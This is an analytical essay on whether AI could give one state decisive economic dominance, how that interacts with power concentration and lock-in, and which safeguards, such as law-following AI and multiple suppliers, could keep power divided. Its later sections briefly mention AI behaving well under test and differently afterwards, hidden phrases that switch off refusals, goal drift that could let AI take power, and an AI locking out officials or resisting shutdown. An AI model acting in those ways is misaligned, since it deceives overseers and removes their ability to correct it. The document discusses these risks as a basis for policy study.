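| Hardware is plentiful | λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ | The same two conditions |
| Hardware is scarce | λz < τ, λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ | λz < τ and four conditions on technology, hardware and capital together, one of which is equivalent to λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ |

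If any condition in a cell fails, even a small lead grows. Slow capital markets can delay this but cannot make the lead shrink.

Sytsma's "development flywheel" scenario is meant to show that a lead can become decisive even when rivals copy quickly. All three gaps shrink by themselves at a rate of 0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. Deployment outgrows hardware almost immediately, so the conditions for scarce hardware apply. With fast capital, the first two hold, because −0.2 is less than τ (0.5) and λx + λh + μ is −0.3. The third fails:

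λx·(λh + μ) = (−0.2) × (−0.2 + 0.1) = 0.02

β·μ = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Since 0.02 is less than 0.09, the gaps widen. Once this growth settles into a steady pattern, the logarithmic gaps rise by about 15% a year, doubling every four and a half years. A leader twice as rich as its rival would be four times as rich after one doubling and 16 times as rich after two.

The result depends heavily on how much of its income the leader puts into hardware. The gaps would close if μ were below about 0.036. Sytsma chose the range of μ to correspond to spending 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, so the flywheel scenario assumes spending on the scale of a war effort. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was a few tenths of a percent of world GDP.

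Scarce hardware can also help the follower catch up. In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario, λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the gaps would widen, because β·ρ, at 0.08, is greater than λx·λz, at 0.0225. With scarce hardware they close, because λx·(λh + μ), at 0.015, is greater than β·μ, at 0.01. A chip shortage therefore hurts the follower only if the leader can buy scarce chips faster than the follower can.

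### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either fast or slowly. Sytsma counted a run as extreme dominance if the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. From an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to do this.

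About half of the runs ended this way, from 39% with a three-month head start and slow capital to 62% with a two-year head start and fast capital. The gaps closed in about a fifth of runs, whatever the length of the head start. In the remaining runs, the gaps were still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer, which few people would call dominance.

These shares depend on how Sytsma set up the runs, so they are not probabilities. Technology reinforced itself in 96% of the runs that reached extreme dominance. But Sytsma drew λx, which is positive when technology reinforces itself, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of all runs. Roughly 78% of those runs ended in extreme dominance, compared with between 5% and 6% of the others. Of the 82 cases of extreme dominance without self-reinforcing technology, 80 resulted from reinvesting income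 in hardware and two from the loop between use and improvement alone.

The upper limit for λx is a rough estimate. Sytsma starts from research suggesting that automated AI research could make software progress about four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of this progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a gap after rivals have copied what they can. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and λx would be positive in roughly four runs in ten.

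Some research supports the idea that technology can reinforce itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, rising to 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a million AI researchers working at once may not achieve a million times as much as one. Even rapid acceleration would not by itself make λx positive, because the leader also has to advance faster than others can copy it. If progress accelerated everywhere,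 the gap could stay the same.

### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma tested two ways a follower could respond once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and its construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for instance through technical standards and rules on government purchasing.

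| Response at its strongest | Extreme dominance avoided where technology reinforces itself | Extreme dominance avoided in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In the flywheel scenario, the strongest form of denial lowers β to 0.63 and μ to 0.07 and makes the technology and hardware gaps shrink slightly faster. The condition for closing the gaps still narrowly fails (0.042 against 0.044). The logarithmic gaps would take more than a century to double instead of four and a half years, so the follower would stay behind but hardly fall any further.

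Denial does badly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma models even the strongest denial as reducing λx by only 0.06, when λx can be as high as 0.5. A policy that cut off the leader's chip supply completely might do much more. Early action also matters a good deal when technology reinforces itself. Strong denial works in about a quarter of these cases if the follower starts very early.

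In a summary for a general audience, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma says weaker early action consistently works better than stronger late action. The results support this less clearly when technology does not reinforce itself. In those cases, the weakest form of denial at a fivefold gap succeeded 30% of the time and the strongest 93%, and starting strong denial somewhat earlier made little difference. Those cases also leave more time to act, since the median run took about 14.5 years to reach extreme dominance, compared with about 10 when technology reinforced itself.

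A follower can use denial only if it controls something the leader needs. At present, the leader, the United States, imposes most of the restrictions on a rival's access to chips. China could not easily restrict American access to chips in return, although it might restrict other supplies.

### If AI cannot replace every worker

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a country's labour is its people plus its AI agents, with each agent counted as between 1 and 16 people. Under this assumption, adding agents always adds labour, and the country is never held back by tasks that only a person can do. Davidson's argument needs a similar assumption, because it relies on AI and robots taking over physical as well as mental work.

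Suppose a product requires ten tasks that take a day each, and AI makes nine of them 100 times faster. The product now takes 1.09 days, so production is about nine times as fast. Making the AI another 100 times faster would barely help, because a person still needs a day for the last task. Economists call such tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

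Sytsma also derives a version in which AI replaces people imperfectly, and finds that dominance is still possible, with different timing. This version covers only the case where enough AI can make up for having few people. It does not cover true weak links, where some human work remains essential no matter how much AI a country has. Both models are therefore most useful for a world in which AI has already removed nearly all the weak links, and are little help in predicting how soon that might happen.

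Economists disagree widely about how much AI will speed up growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios based on their work with more radical ones. At the low end, a study by Daron Acemoglu implies that AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth. At the high end, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. The low estimate is sensitive to the data used. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies Acemoglu's method to newer experiments on how much time AI saves professionals, and arrives at about 20% higher productivity over ten years, or 1.8% a year.

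Weak-link models also give very different results depending on how quickly automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) finds that past automation helped mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti project output only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario, and argues that even this is too low. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

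The best evidence on what experts think comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent expected US growth of 2.5% a year, a little above official forecasts. The 69 economists in the survey gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5%.

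AI has advanced quickly since then, so the economists might now think the rapid scenario is more likely. But this would not change their forecasts much, because they disagree with people like Davidson mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists some of their reasons, including the time it takes to build power stations and the decades that passed before electricity raised productivity. These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but they are less convincing for an economy in which robots can build the power stations. Several economists admitted they were very uncertain about such a world.

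If the United States grew by 3.5% a year for 20 years and everyone else by 2.5%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 29%. If it grew by 30% a year for ten years while everyone else stayed at 2.5%, its share would reach 78%. But 30% growth everywhere would leave its share at 25%, so a boom alone would not make the country dominant.

### How fast rivals have caught up

The clearest recent test of diffusion came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI announced o1, despite US controls on chip exports. Davidson says DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still only some months behind the strongest public American ones.

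This is good evidence that keeping AI techniques secret is hard, which favours Davidson's view of diffusion over Kokotajlo's. However, if progress speeds up while the lag stays at a few months, the follower's AI will fall further behind in ability. The real lag may also be longer than it looks, because the American companies have unreleased models.

The test also covers only one of Sytsma's four gaps. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that a country can match its rival's best models and still have fewer chips, or use AI less widely. China could also gain an economic lead without having the best AI, because it has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a very large scale. Export controls that kept China months behind in technology would not necessarily prevent that.

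Both models may also underestimate how quickly lagging countries catch up. In Sytsma's equations, copying closes the same proportion of the gap each year, however large the gap is. But a country that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap could become very large and then stop widening, rather than grow without limit.

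### Models without governments

Neither Davidson nor Sytsma models government institutions directly. Davidson considers whether a country could coordinate well enough to block diffusion, but not how its parliament, courts or ministries would decide to do so. Sytsma assumes that each bloc uses its resources efficiently and keeps control of its AI. Sytsma also leaves out alliances, other countries and most political responses.

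Sytsma's model would therefore capture a state's reliance on AI only indirectly. If AI officials approved data centres and power stations faster, the leading country might turn more of its income into hardware, which would raise μ. If they approved the wrong projects and nobody could correct the mistakes, μ might fall. The model cannot show which would happen, so it provides no evidence that a country would outgrow its rivals by replacing its civil service with AI.

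The models also measure only a country's total income, not who receives it. As AI takes over work in Sytsma's model, a growing part of labour's 70% share of income goes to whoever owns the AI instead of to human workers. A bloc could become 100 times as rich as its rival while most of its own citizens earned almost nothing from their work.

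## How control at home and dominance abroad could reinforce each other

Whether the leading country outgrows the others could depend on who governs it. To outgrow them, it would probably have to ban many of its own companies' exports so that its technology doesn't spread. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power with obedient AI could impose such a ban even if the public opposed it.

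Suppose the ban costs each household $5,000 a year for four years. An elected government would have to defend it in at least one election, against opponents funded by companies that had lost exports. A ruler whose AI runs the ministries, factories and police would not face an election, and a strike would not stop the factories.

If the ban works and the country becomes dominant, nobody outside it can force the ruler out. Foreigners have ended some of the worst dictatorships. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, and lost power when Vietnam invaded. Without neighbours able to invade, a ruler could last longer and use the time to extend the country's lead. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes a similar path, in which the new rulers replace even their closest allies with loyal AI, gain control over the rest of the world, and perhaps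 stay in power indefinitely.

Neither control at home nor dominance abroad necessarily leads to the other. An alliance of democracies, rather than a dictatorship, might become dominant. Dictators have also often weakened their own countries. Stalin had most of the Red Army's highest commanders shot or imprisoned in the late 1930s, and the army then fought badly against Finland. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best physicists. AI would remove this weakness only if it could do the work of such officers and physicists.

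### Four possible outcomes

Because the links can fail separately, a state could have either kind of power without the other.

| Outcome | People inside the state | People outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Power concentrated at home, state dominant abroad | No influence over the ruler and nowhere to flee | Subject to a ruler they cannot vote out, bargain with or escape |
| Concentrated but not dominant | No influence, but exile and foreign help are possible | Keep their own governments, next to an armed dictatorship |
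| Dominant but democratic | Can vote the government out, and are probably rich | Depend on an electorate they do not belong to |
| Neither | Keep their rights, but could still lose influence gradually | Keep their independence, with some risk of war between rivals |

The second outcome would resemble North Korea with better technology. For most people living there, it might be hardly better than the first. But some could leave, and others could learn from foreign broadcasts that life was different elsewhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives as one of its main arguments against world government that people could no longer "vote with their feet" by leaving places with bad policies.

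The third outcome would be much better for citizens of the dominant state, but outsiders have less reason to welcome it. Britain's parliament grew steadily more representative during the nineteenth century, while Britain ruled hundreds of millions of Indians who could not vote in its elections. A dominant democracy might treat outsiders well, but they would have no way to make it do so.

A democracy's dominance might also depend on something its voters do not control, such as a private company's rockets. Who commanded the rockets would then matter as much as who won the election. In a podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space.

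80,000 Hours lists some possible benefits of extreme concentration: no war between great powers, less pressure to rush unsafe AI, and fewer people able to build biological weapons. It adds that rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* casts doubt on that last point. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and in Caplan's view only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep power. The rest served to remake people into willing servants, and a ruler who wanted that would still want it once secure in power.

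### How dictatorships have ended

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, examined how autocrats who had ruled for 20 years or more lost power after the Cold War. Death in office was the most common way (31%), ahead of popular revolt (24%) and coups (10%). The political scientist Milan Svolik has found that newer dictators have more to fear from their own circle than long-ruling ones.

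A dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor also studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. The comparison is a little unfair because many coups and civil wars are attempts to destroy the regime. A year is also a short time. Still, the findings suggest that an immortal dictator would add less to a regime's survival than one might expect.

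A ruler's death matters more for how a regime behaves than for whether it survives. In extracts from his chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao, though both ruling parties stayed in power. An AI system that kept pursuing the dead ruler's aims would have prevented that relief. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an extreme version in which Stalin trains an AI to imitate him closely and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it.

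Elites often split over who will succeed the ruler. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, handed his office to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, the successor forced him out of that post and arrested his intelligence chief. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe because of his apparent plan to have his wife succeed him. A ruler served by AI would need a smaller inner circle, and an AI successor would have no family or faction. But the few engineers who could run the AI would still have leverage over the ruler.

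Gleditsch, Olar and Radean write in *Going, going, gone?* that revolts work in two ways. People who refuse to comply make the country harder to govern, and their protests make members of the ruling coalition more likely to defect. AI could weaken both effects by doing the work that strikers refuse to do and by replacing the officers who might change sides. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that the security forces usually decide the outcome, either by declining to protect the leader or by removing him.

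Revolt may be a weaker restraint on rulers than it looks, in which case AI that prevents revolt would remove less of a check on them. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, criticises the economist Ludwig von Mises for thinking that dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow. The fall of a dictator also doesn't usually bring democracy. *New Data Set*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Many countries still became democracies this way, and democratisation has become more common since the Cold War.

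War ended Hitler's rule and Saddam Hussein's, though foreign occupation has rarely removed long-serving dictators since the Cold War. Dominance abroad would completely remove the danger that a foreign power will overthrow a dictator. But a dictator with nuclear weapons that can survive an attack is already fairly safe from invasion, so dominance adds less protection than it would have in 1939.

Foreign countries also put pressure on dictatorships in peacetime. Caplan describes a "totalitarian dilemma" in which a regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it, but has to expose them to the outside world to keep up with freer rivals, and that exposure may destroy their belief. Caplan therefore sees two great dangers, any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and any movement towards world government. With AI, a regime might not need world government to survive. If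 AI systems read the foreign journals and copied the foreign machines, the regime could keep up with its rivals without exposing its future leaders to the outside world.

### What lock-in would require

Lock-in means that a political order has become so stable that it is very unlikely ever to change. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a broader definition, under which a feature of society is locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has fallen sharply. A society locked in this sense may keep changing, but only within a narrow range.

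MacAskill summarises their account of how a dominant power could lock in a constitution. It trains an AI to understand the document and makes enforcing it the AI's goal. Police and military AI systems have to obey the constitution, ask the first AI about unclear cases, and stop anyone from building systems that would not obey. The government stores copies of the first AI in several places. Later systems may change as they learn, so the government occasionally reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

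The constitution could protect free speech rather than serve a tyrant, and two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. But locking in a constitution would preserve its drafters' mistakes along with their principles. If the United States had locked in its 1787 constitution with no means of amendment, slavery might still be legal there.

An ordinary dictatorship has little chance of lasting a thousand years. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and practically none of surviving a millennium. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its risk of falling would have to be about 0.07% a year.

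MacAskill argues that rulers would not need such security at the start. If they could hold power for 10 years, they might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance of falling is 10% in the first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and keeps halving as the periods double. The chance of never falling is then about 81%. If the risk instead stayed at 10% in each period, the government would have about a 48% chance of lasting seven periods, or 1,270 years, and would certainly fall eventually. The argument therefore requires each period of rule to make the next much safer, and past dictatorships offer only weak support for this. Long-serving leaders become harder for insiders to remove, but they also grow out of touch and make mistakes, as Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out.

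### Reasons to doubt permanent rule

MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power, but thinks it unlikely because nobody would be able to argue with them. He also expects people who seize power to be unusually prone to traits such as sadism and narcissism. There is some evidence that leaders are less greedy for power than this suggests. Kristin McKie, cited by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, found that only about a third of leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed. But these leaders were all subject to term limits, and people who have just staged a coup are a more dangerous group.

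AI systems can also fail or drift from their original goals. Reloading an old copy would reveal drift, but it would not help if the original was flawed. The old copy would also have to judge situations that its makers never imagined, such as whether a law on property covers a mind running on a computer. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a goal and be sure that the AI has adopted it. A ruler who relied on AI before this problem was solved might lose power to it, and that outcome would also be lasting.

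Successors might quarrel even if they were copies of the same person. A Politburo of Stalins would be unwilling to share power with anyone else, and its members might not make an exception for one another. AI trained to serve a constitution avoids this problem because it need not want power for itself. A contributor to the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* also argues against dynasties, on the grounds that the accidents of heredity ruin a family's plans within a few generations. One reply is that a world government might first use genetic engineering to make everyone else docile.

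Armed rivals are a good reason to doubt that one regime could rule the world, but a weaker reason to expect any particular dictatorship to fall. MacAskill suggests that if new technology made defence much easier than attack, countries could keep their territory indefinitely, along with whatever government they had at the time. The world might then contain several permanent dictatorships, none of them dominant. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. This is a valid objection to calling such rule permanent, but the rule could still last until then.

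80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls the whole project "a tall order", because a regime would have to gain dominance and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. A chain of uncertain steps can be improbable even when each step is believable. The numbers here are invented to show how this works:

| Step | Invented probability, if the earlier steps happen |
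|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do most of a leading state's work | 50% |
| A small group seizes control of that state | 10% |
| The group keeps control of its AI | 60% |
| The state becomes dominant | 20% |
| The regime then lasts a thousand years | 30% |

Multiplied together, these figures give 0.18%, or about 1 in 550. The last two might be too low if their author estimated each step separately and overlooked how the steps affect one another. According to the combined argument, a group that can impose any hardship on its citizens is more likely to achieve dominance, and a dominant regime is more likely to last. If that doubles both figures, the result is 0.72%, four times as high. But the coup could also make dominance less likely. If it led to purges and civil unrest that cut the chance of dominance to 10%, while dominance still doubled the regime's chance of lasting, the result would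 be 0.18% again.

The table also covers only one route. An existing company, alliance or dictatorship could reach the same end, so the total risk is higher than the risk from this route alone. Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His figure allows for any cause and covers a much longer period than the table. He admits that it involves guesswork, and it is probably best read as a claim that the danger is too large to ignore.

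### The danger of falling behind

A democracy could avoid giving its leaders obedient AI by keeping AI out of government altogether. But an autocracy might not hold back, and could become strong enough to dictate terms to the democracy, whose citizens would then still control their government but find that it had little power left.

How serious this is depends on where the democracy refuses to use AI. Suppose that caution about AI in civilian offices slowed its annual growth from 3.5% to 2.5%. After 20 years its economy would be about 18% smaller than it could have been. That would be a large loss, but it would not mean giving in to a rival state. Refusing AI in air defence, cyber defence or weapons research could be far more dangerous, especially for a country without nuclear weapons or reliable allies.

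An autocracy would not necessarily adopt AI faster than a democracy. Forethought points out that someone could use AI to seize power in either. A party leadership that put AI in charge of its army would have to worry about whoever gave the AI its orders, and might prefer human generals it knew how to watch.

Fear of a rival can produce the concentration of power that a democracy is trying to avoid. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American company automates AI research in 2029, with Chinese competitors only months behind. The US government puts all AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives, and the leading company gets three of the nine seats. Later the president wants to block that company's merger with a rival, but the council's economic models predict that China would then overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035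 the American economy has tripled while others have stagnated, and the executives could seize control of the council and dictate terms to other nations if they needed to.

Democracies have concentrated power in an emergency and given it back. Britain postponed its general election throughout the Second World War, under laws that parliament had to renew each year. In July 1945, weeks after victory in Europe, voters removed Winston Churchill. But his government had depended on millions of soldiers and factory workers, who would hardly have accepted a permanent postponement. A government that relied on AI in place of such people might not need their acceptance.

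If both worries are right, a democracy can lose its freedom by refusing AI or by rushing to adopt it. But the two dangers have partly different causes. Whether a state falls behind other states depends mostly on how much AI it uses and how well, while the concentration of power depends more on whose orders the AI follows. A country could buy AI for its air defences and still have its parliament decide what those systems may do.

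The aims conflict when safeguards slow a country down or make its secrets harder to keep. Suppose a legal review delays each new military system by two months. A country with a 12-month lead would still be ahead, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind. Governments are therefore more tempted to skip the review when the race is close. Giving parliament's staff access to the strongest AI makes a secret takeover harder, but it also gives foreign spies more people to recruit.

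Countries could avoid the choice if they all held back. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. A country that did this alone would fall behind, so the plan needs rivals to agree and some way to check that they comply. An international body strong enough to stop states from cheating might also be strong enough to rule them, which is the movement towards world government that Caplan warns about. Inspectors who could only report violations would be much less dangerous but easier to defy.

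A democracy that won the AI race could still fall to a coup. The larger its lead, the more power the coup's leaders would gain, and the consequences would affect people in every other country.

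## Ways to use AI in government and keep power divided

Citizens need protection from a government with powerful AI, but they also need a government that works. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. Bullock and colleagues apply this idea to AGI. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state that suppresses its citizens, and the "absent Leviathan", which is too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights.

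The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can help either side. AI could help both at once. Suppose a country has 10 million taxpayers and 1,000 tax auditors who each complete 50 audits a year, so the tax agency audits 0.5% of taxpayers annually. If people use AI to make their finances so complicated that an audit takes five times as long, the rate falls to 0.1% and cheating becomes much safer. If the agency instead uses AI to complete audits 100 times faster, it can audit half of all taxpayers every year.

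An agency that found every mistake would have great power, because many laws work only if officials overlook small violations. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police usually ignore this, but it led to a recall in 2022. If almost every tax return contained some punishable mistake, whoever decided which penalties to waive would have power over almost everyone. Bullock and colleagues see one benefit in strict enforcement, which might force legislatures to repeal bad rules.

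The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes how a state could become too weak. In its scenario for the early 2030s, AI accountants make everyone's taxes so complicated that audits collapse, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and businesses turn to private AI judges. After 2040, many cities are company towns with checkpoints at their borders, and few people without private security travel outside secure zones.

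The essay's main precedent is the New York taxi trade, where ride-hailing apps cut taxis' share of trips from about 90% to 10% in five years. A taxi commission is much easier to replace than a court, since private arbitrators still rely on the state to enforce their rulings. But the large number of AI-written claims in German social courts suggests that the early steps are realistic. The essay also lists as an advantage that private companies don't have to respect people's rights in the way governments do, though this might not be an advantage for people who can't afford to move to another company's town.

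### An order to an AI-run tax agency

Suppose AI now runs this country's tax agency, and the president wants it to investigate 500 political opponents. The president could openly send it a list of names, or could disguise the order by demanding audits of everyone who gave money to certain charities whose donors mostly support the opposition.

In September 1972 Richard Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the US tax commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 490 people connected to the campaign of Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe.

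In 1998 Congress made it a crime for a president or White House staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and required any employee who receives such a request to report it. Replacing the staff with AI would remove the people who have to report the crime, because an AI system is not an employee. The law also might not cover a disguised order to audit whole groups of donors, because it concerns particular taxpayers.

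Several safeguards could stop one or both versions of the order.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Who has to act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Machines carrying out crimes that staff would refuse to commit | Legislatures, agencies and developers | Developers have published rules, but a legal requirement is only a proposal |
| Several independent suppliers | One person or company controlling every system | Agencies that buy AI | Partial, since the US government buys from several companies |
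| Limits on the force one person can direct | A takeover by whoever commands the machines | Legislatures and armed forces | Mostly a proposal |
| AI for legislatures, courts and auditors | Abuse too large or complex for people to notice | Legislatures, through their budgets | Early use, mainly for drafting and research |
| Human posts required by law | The loss of everyone who could refuse | Legislatures | Scattered rules, such as Germany's limits on automated decisions |
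| Rights to explanation and appeal | Decisions that nobody can challenge | Legislatures and courts | Common, but with large exceptions |
| AI tools for citizens | People losing track of what their government does | Parliaments, charities and companies | Small projects |

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". A law-following agent could not be singularly loyal to a leader, because no leader's orders could outrank the law.

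Officials obey the law partly because they fear punishment or a lawsuit, and an AI agent has no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. The prisoner could not sue an AI warden, because it is not a legal person. In a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner could not sue the government either, and the medical staff would not be liable because the AI deceived them, so the prisoner would get no compensation.

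Testing AI before the government uses it could avoid this problem. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that Congress pay for government AI agents only if the government first proves, by a method Congress specifies, that the agents follow the law. They care most about coercive work such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, and would leave agencies free to experiment with AI on harmless tasks such as writing leaflets for national parks.

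A modern AI system should easily recognise that the president's open order is illegal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025. It is harder to be sure that the system will refuse to carry out the order. A model may behave well during a test and differently afterwards, or its makers may have built in a secret phrase that switches off its refusals.

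Handling the disguised order also requires legal judgement. The AI could rely on its own reading of the law, but an eccentric reading might disrupt the whole government. It could instead predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing, but point out that many rules binding the executive never come before a court. The AI would also have to exclude some ways of winning a case from its prediction, such as bribing the judge.

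Another difficulty, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), is that actions that are harmless when people take them may be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. The law may allow an agency to audit every donor to a charity only because no agency ever had enough staff to do it. Laws that depend on intent are also hard to apply to AI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that a tax agency's AI could single out the president's opponents without leaving any record of a conscious decision, making political discrimination hard to prove in court.

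A determined president could get around a law-following AI in at least two ways. One is to change what counts as the law. American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI to refuse to follow such an interpretation. The other is to replace the AI with a more obedient one. They suggest Congress could prevent this by requiring the government to run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified AI. That would make it much harder to replace the AI secretly, but it would give great power to whoever issued the certificates.

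Courts could also become too powerful. If every government AI agent followed the latest ruling at once, a single district judge with unusual views could change how the whole government behaved. The law could reduce this danger by having agents obey the judge in the case at hand but wait for a higher court before changing a general rule. But this would delay relief for everyone else if the judge was right.

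### Rules written by AI companies

AI companies already tell their models to follow the law, and some set further limits. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document that the company uses in training to shape Claude's values and behaviour. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a clause from it under which Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

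Because the clause is about legitimacy, it might stop the disguised order even after the president's lawyers had approved it. But Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match *Claude's Constitution*. The company also says that the document covers its main general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A tax agency or an army might well want a specialised model.

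Citizens have little control over these rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic does not specify who must approve changes, though he thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for training AI rather than a source of legal liability, so a taxpayer probably could not sue Anthropic if Claude ignored it.

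The most serious objection to AI that can refuse a government is that it gives power to its makers. An essay in Lawfare argues that real power lies with the company that builds, configures and sells the model, and that treating Claude as a good person hides this.

Basing an AI's refusals on law would take some power away from the company that trains it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that democratic law has more legitimacy than values a company chooses, and that courts can settle disputes about what the law means. A legislature could decide which laws the AI must never break, and an independent body could test whether it obeys them. The company would no longer choose the rules, but it could still cheat because it would still do the training.

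What an AI system does after it refuses also matters. If it declines to audit the president's opponents, the government can still look for another way to do it, but if it then locked the president out of the tax records, it would be taking power for itself or its maker. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse without resisting legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down. That limits the company's power over governments, but a president with legal authority over the system could then have Claude removed.

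### Several suppliers and divided commands

Replacing the AI would be harder if the tax agency needed several systems from different companies. One could choose whom to audit, another check whether the choice was lawful, and a third keep a record the agency cannot alter. The president would have to replace or corrupt all three to keep the investigation effective and secret.

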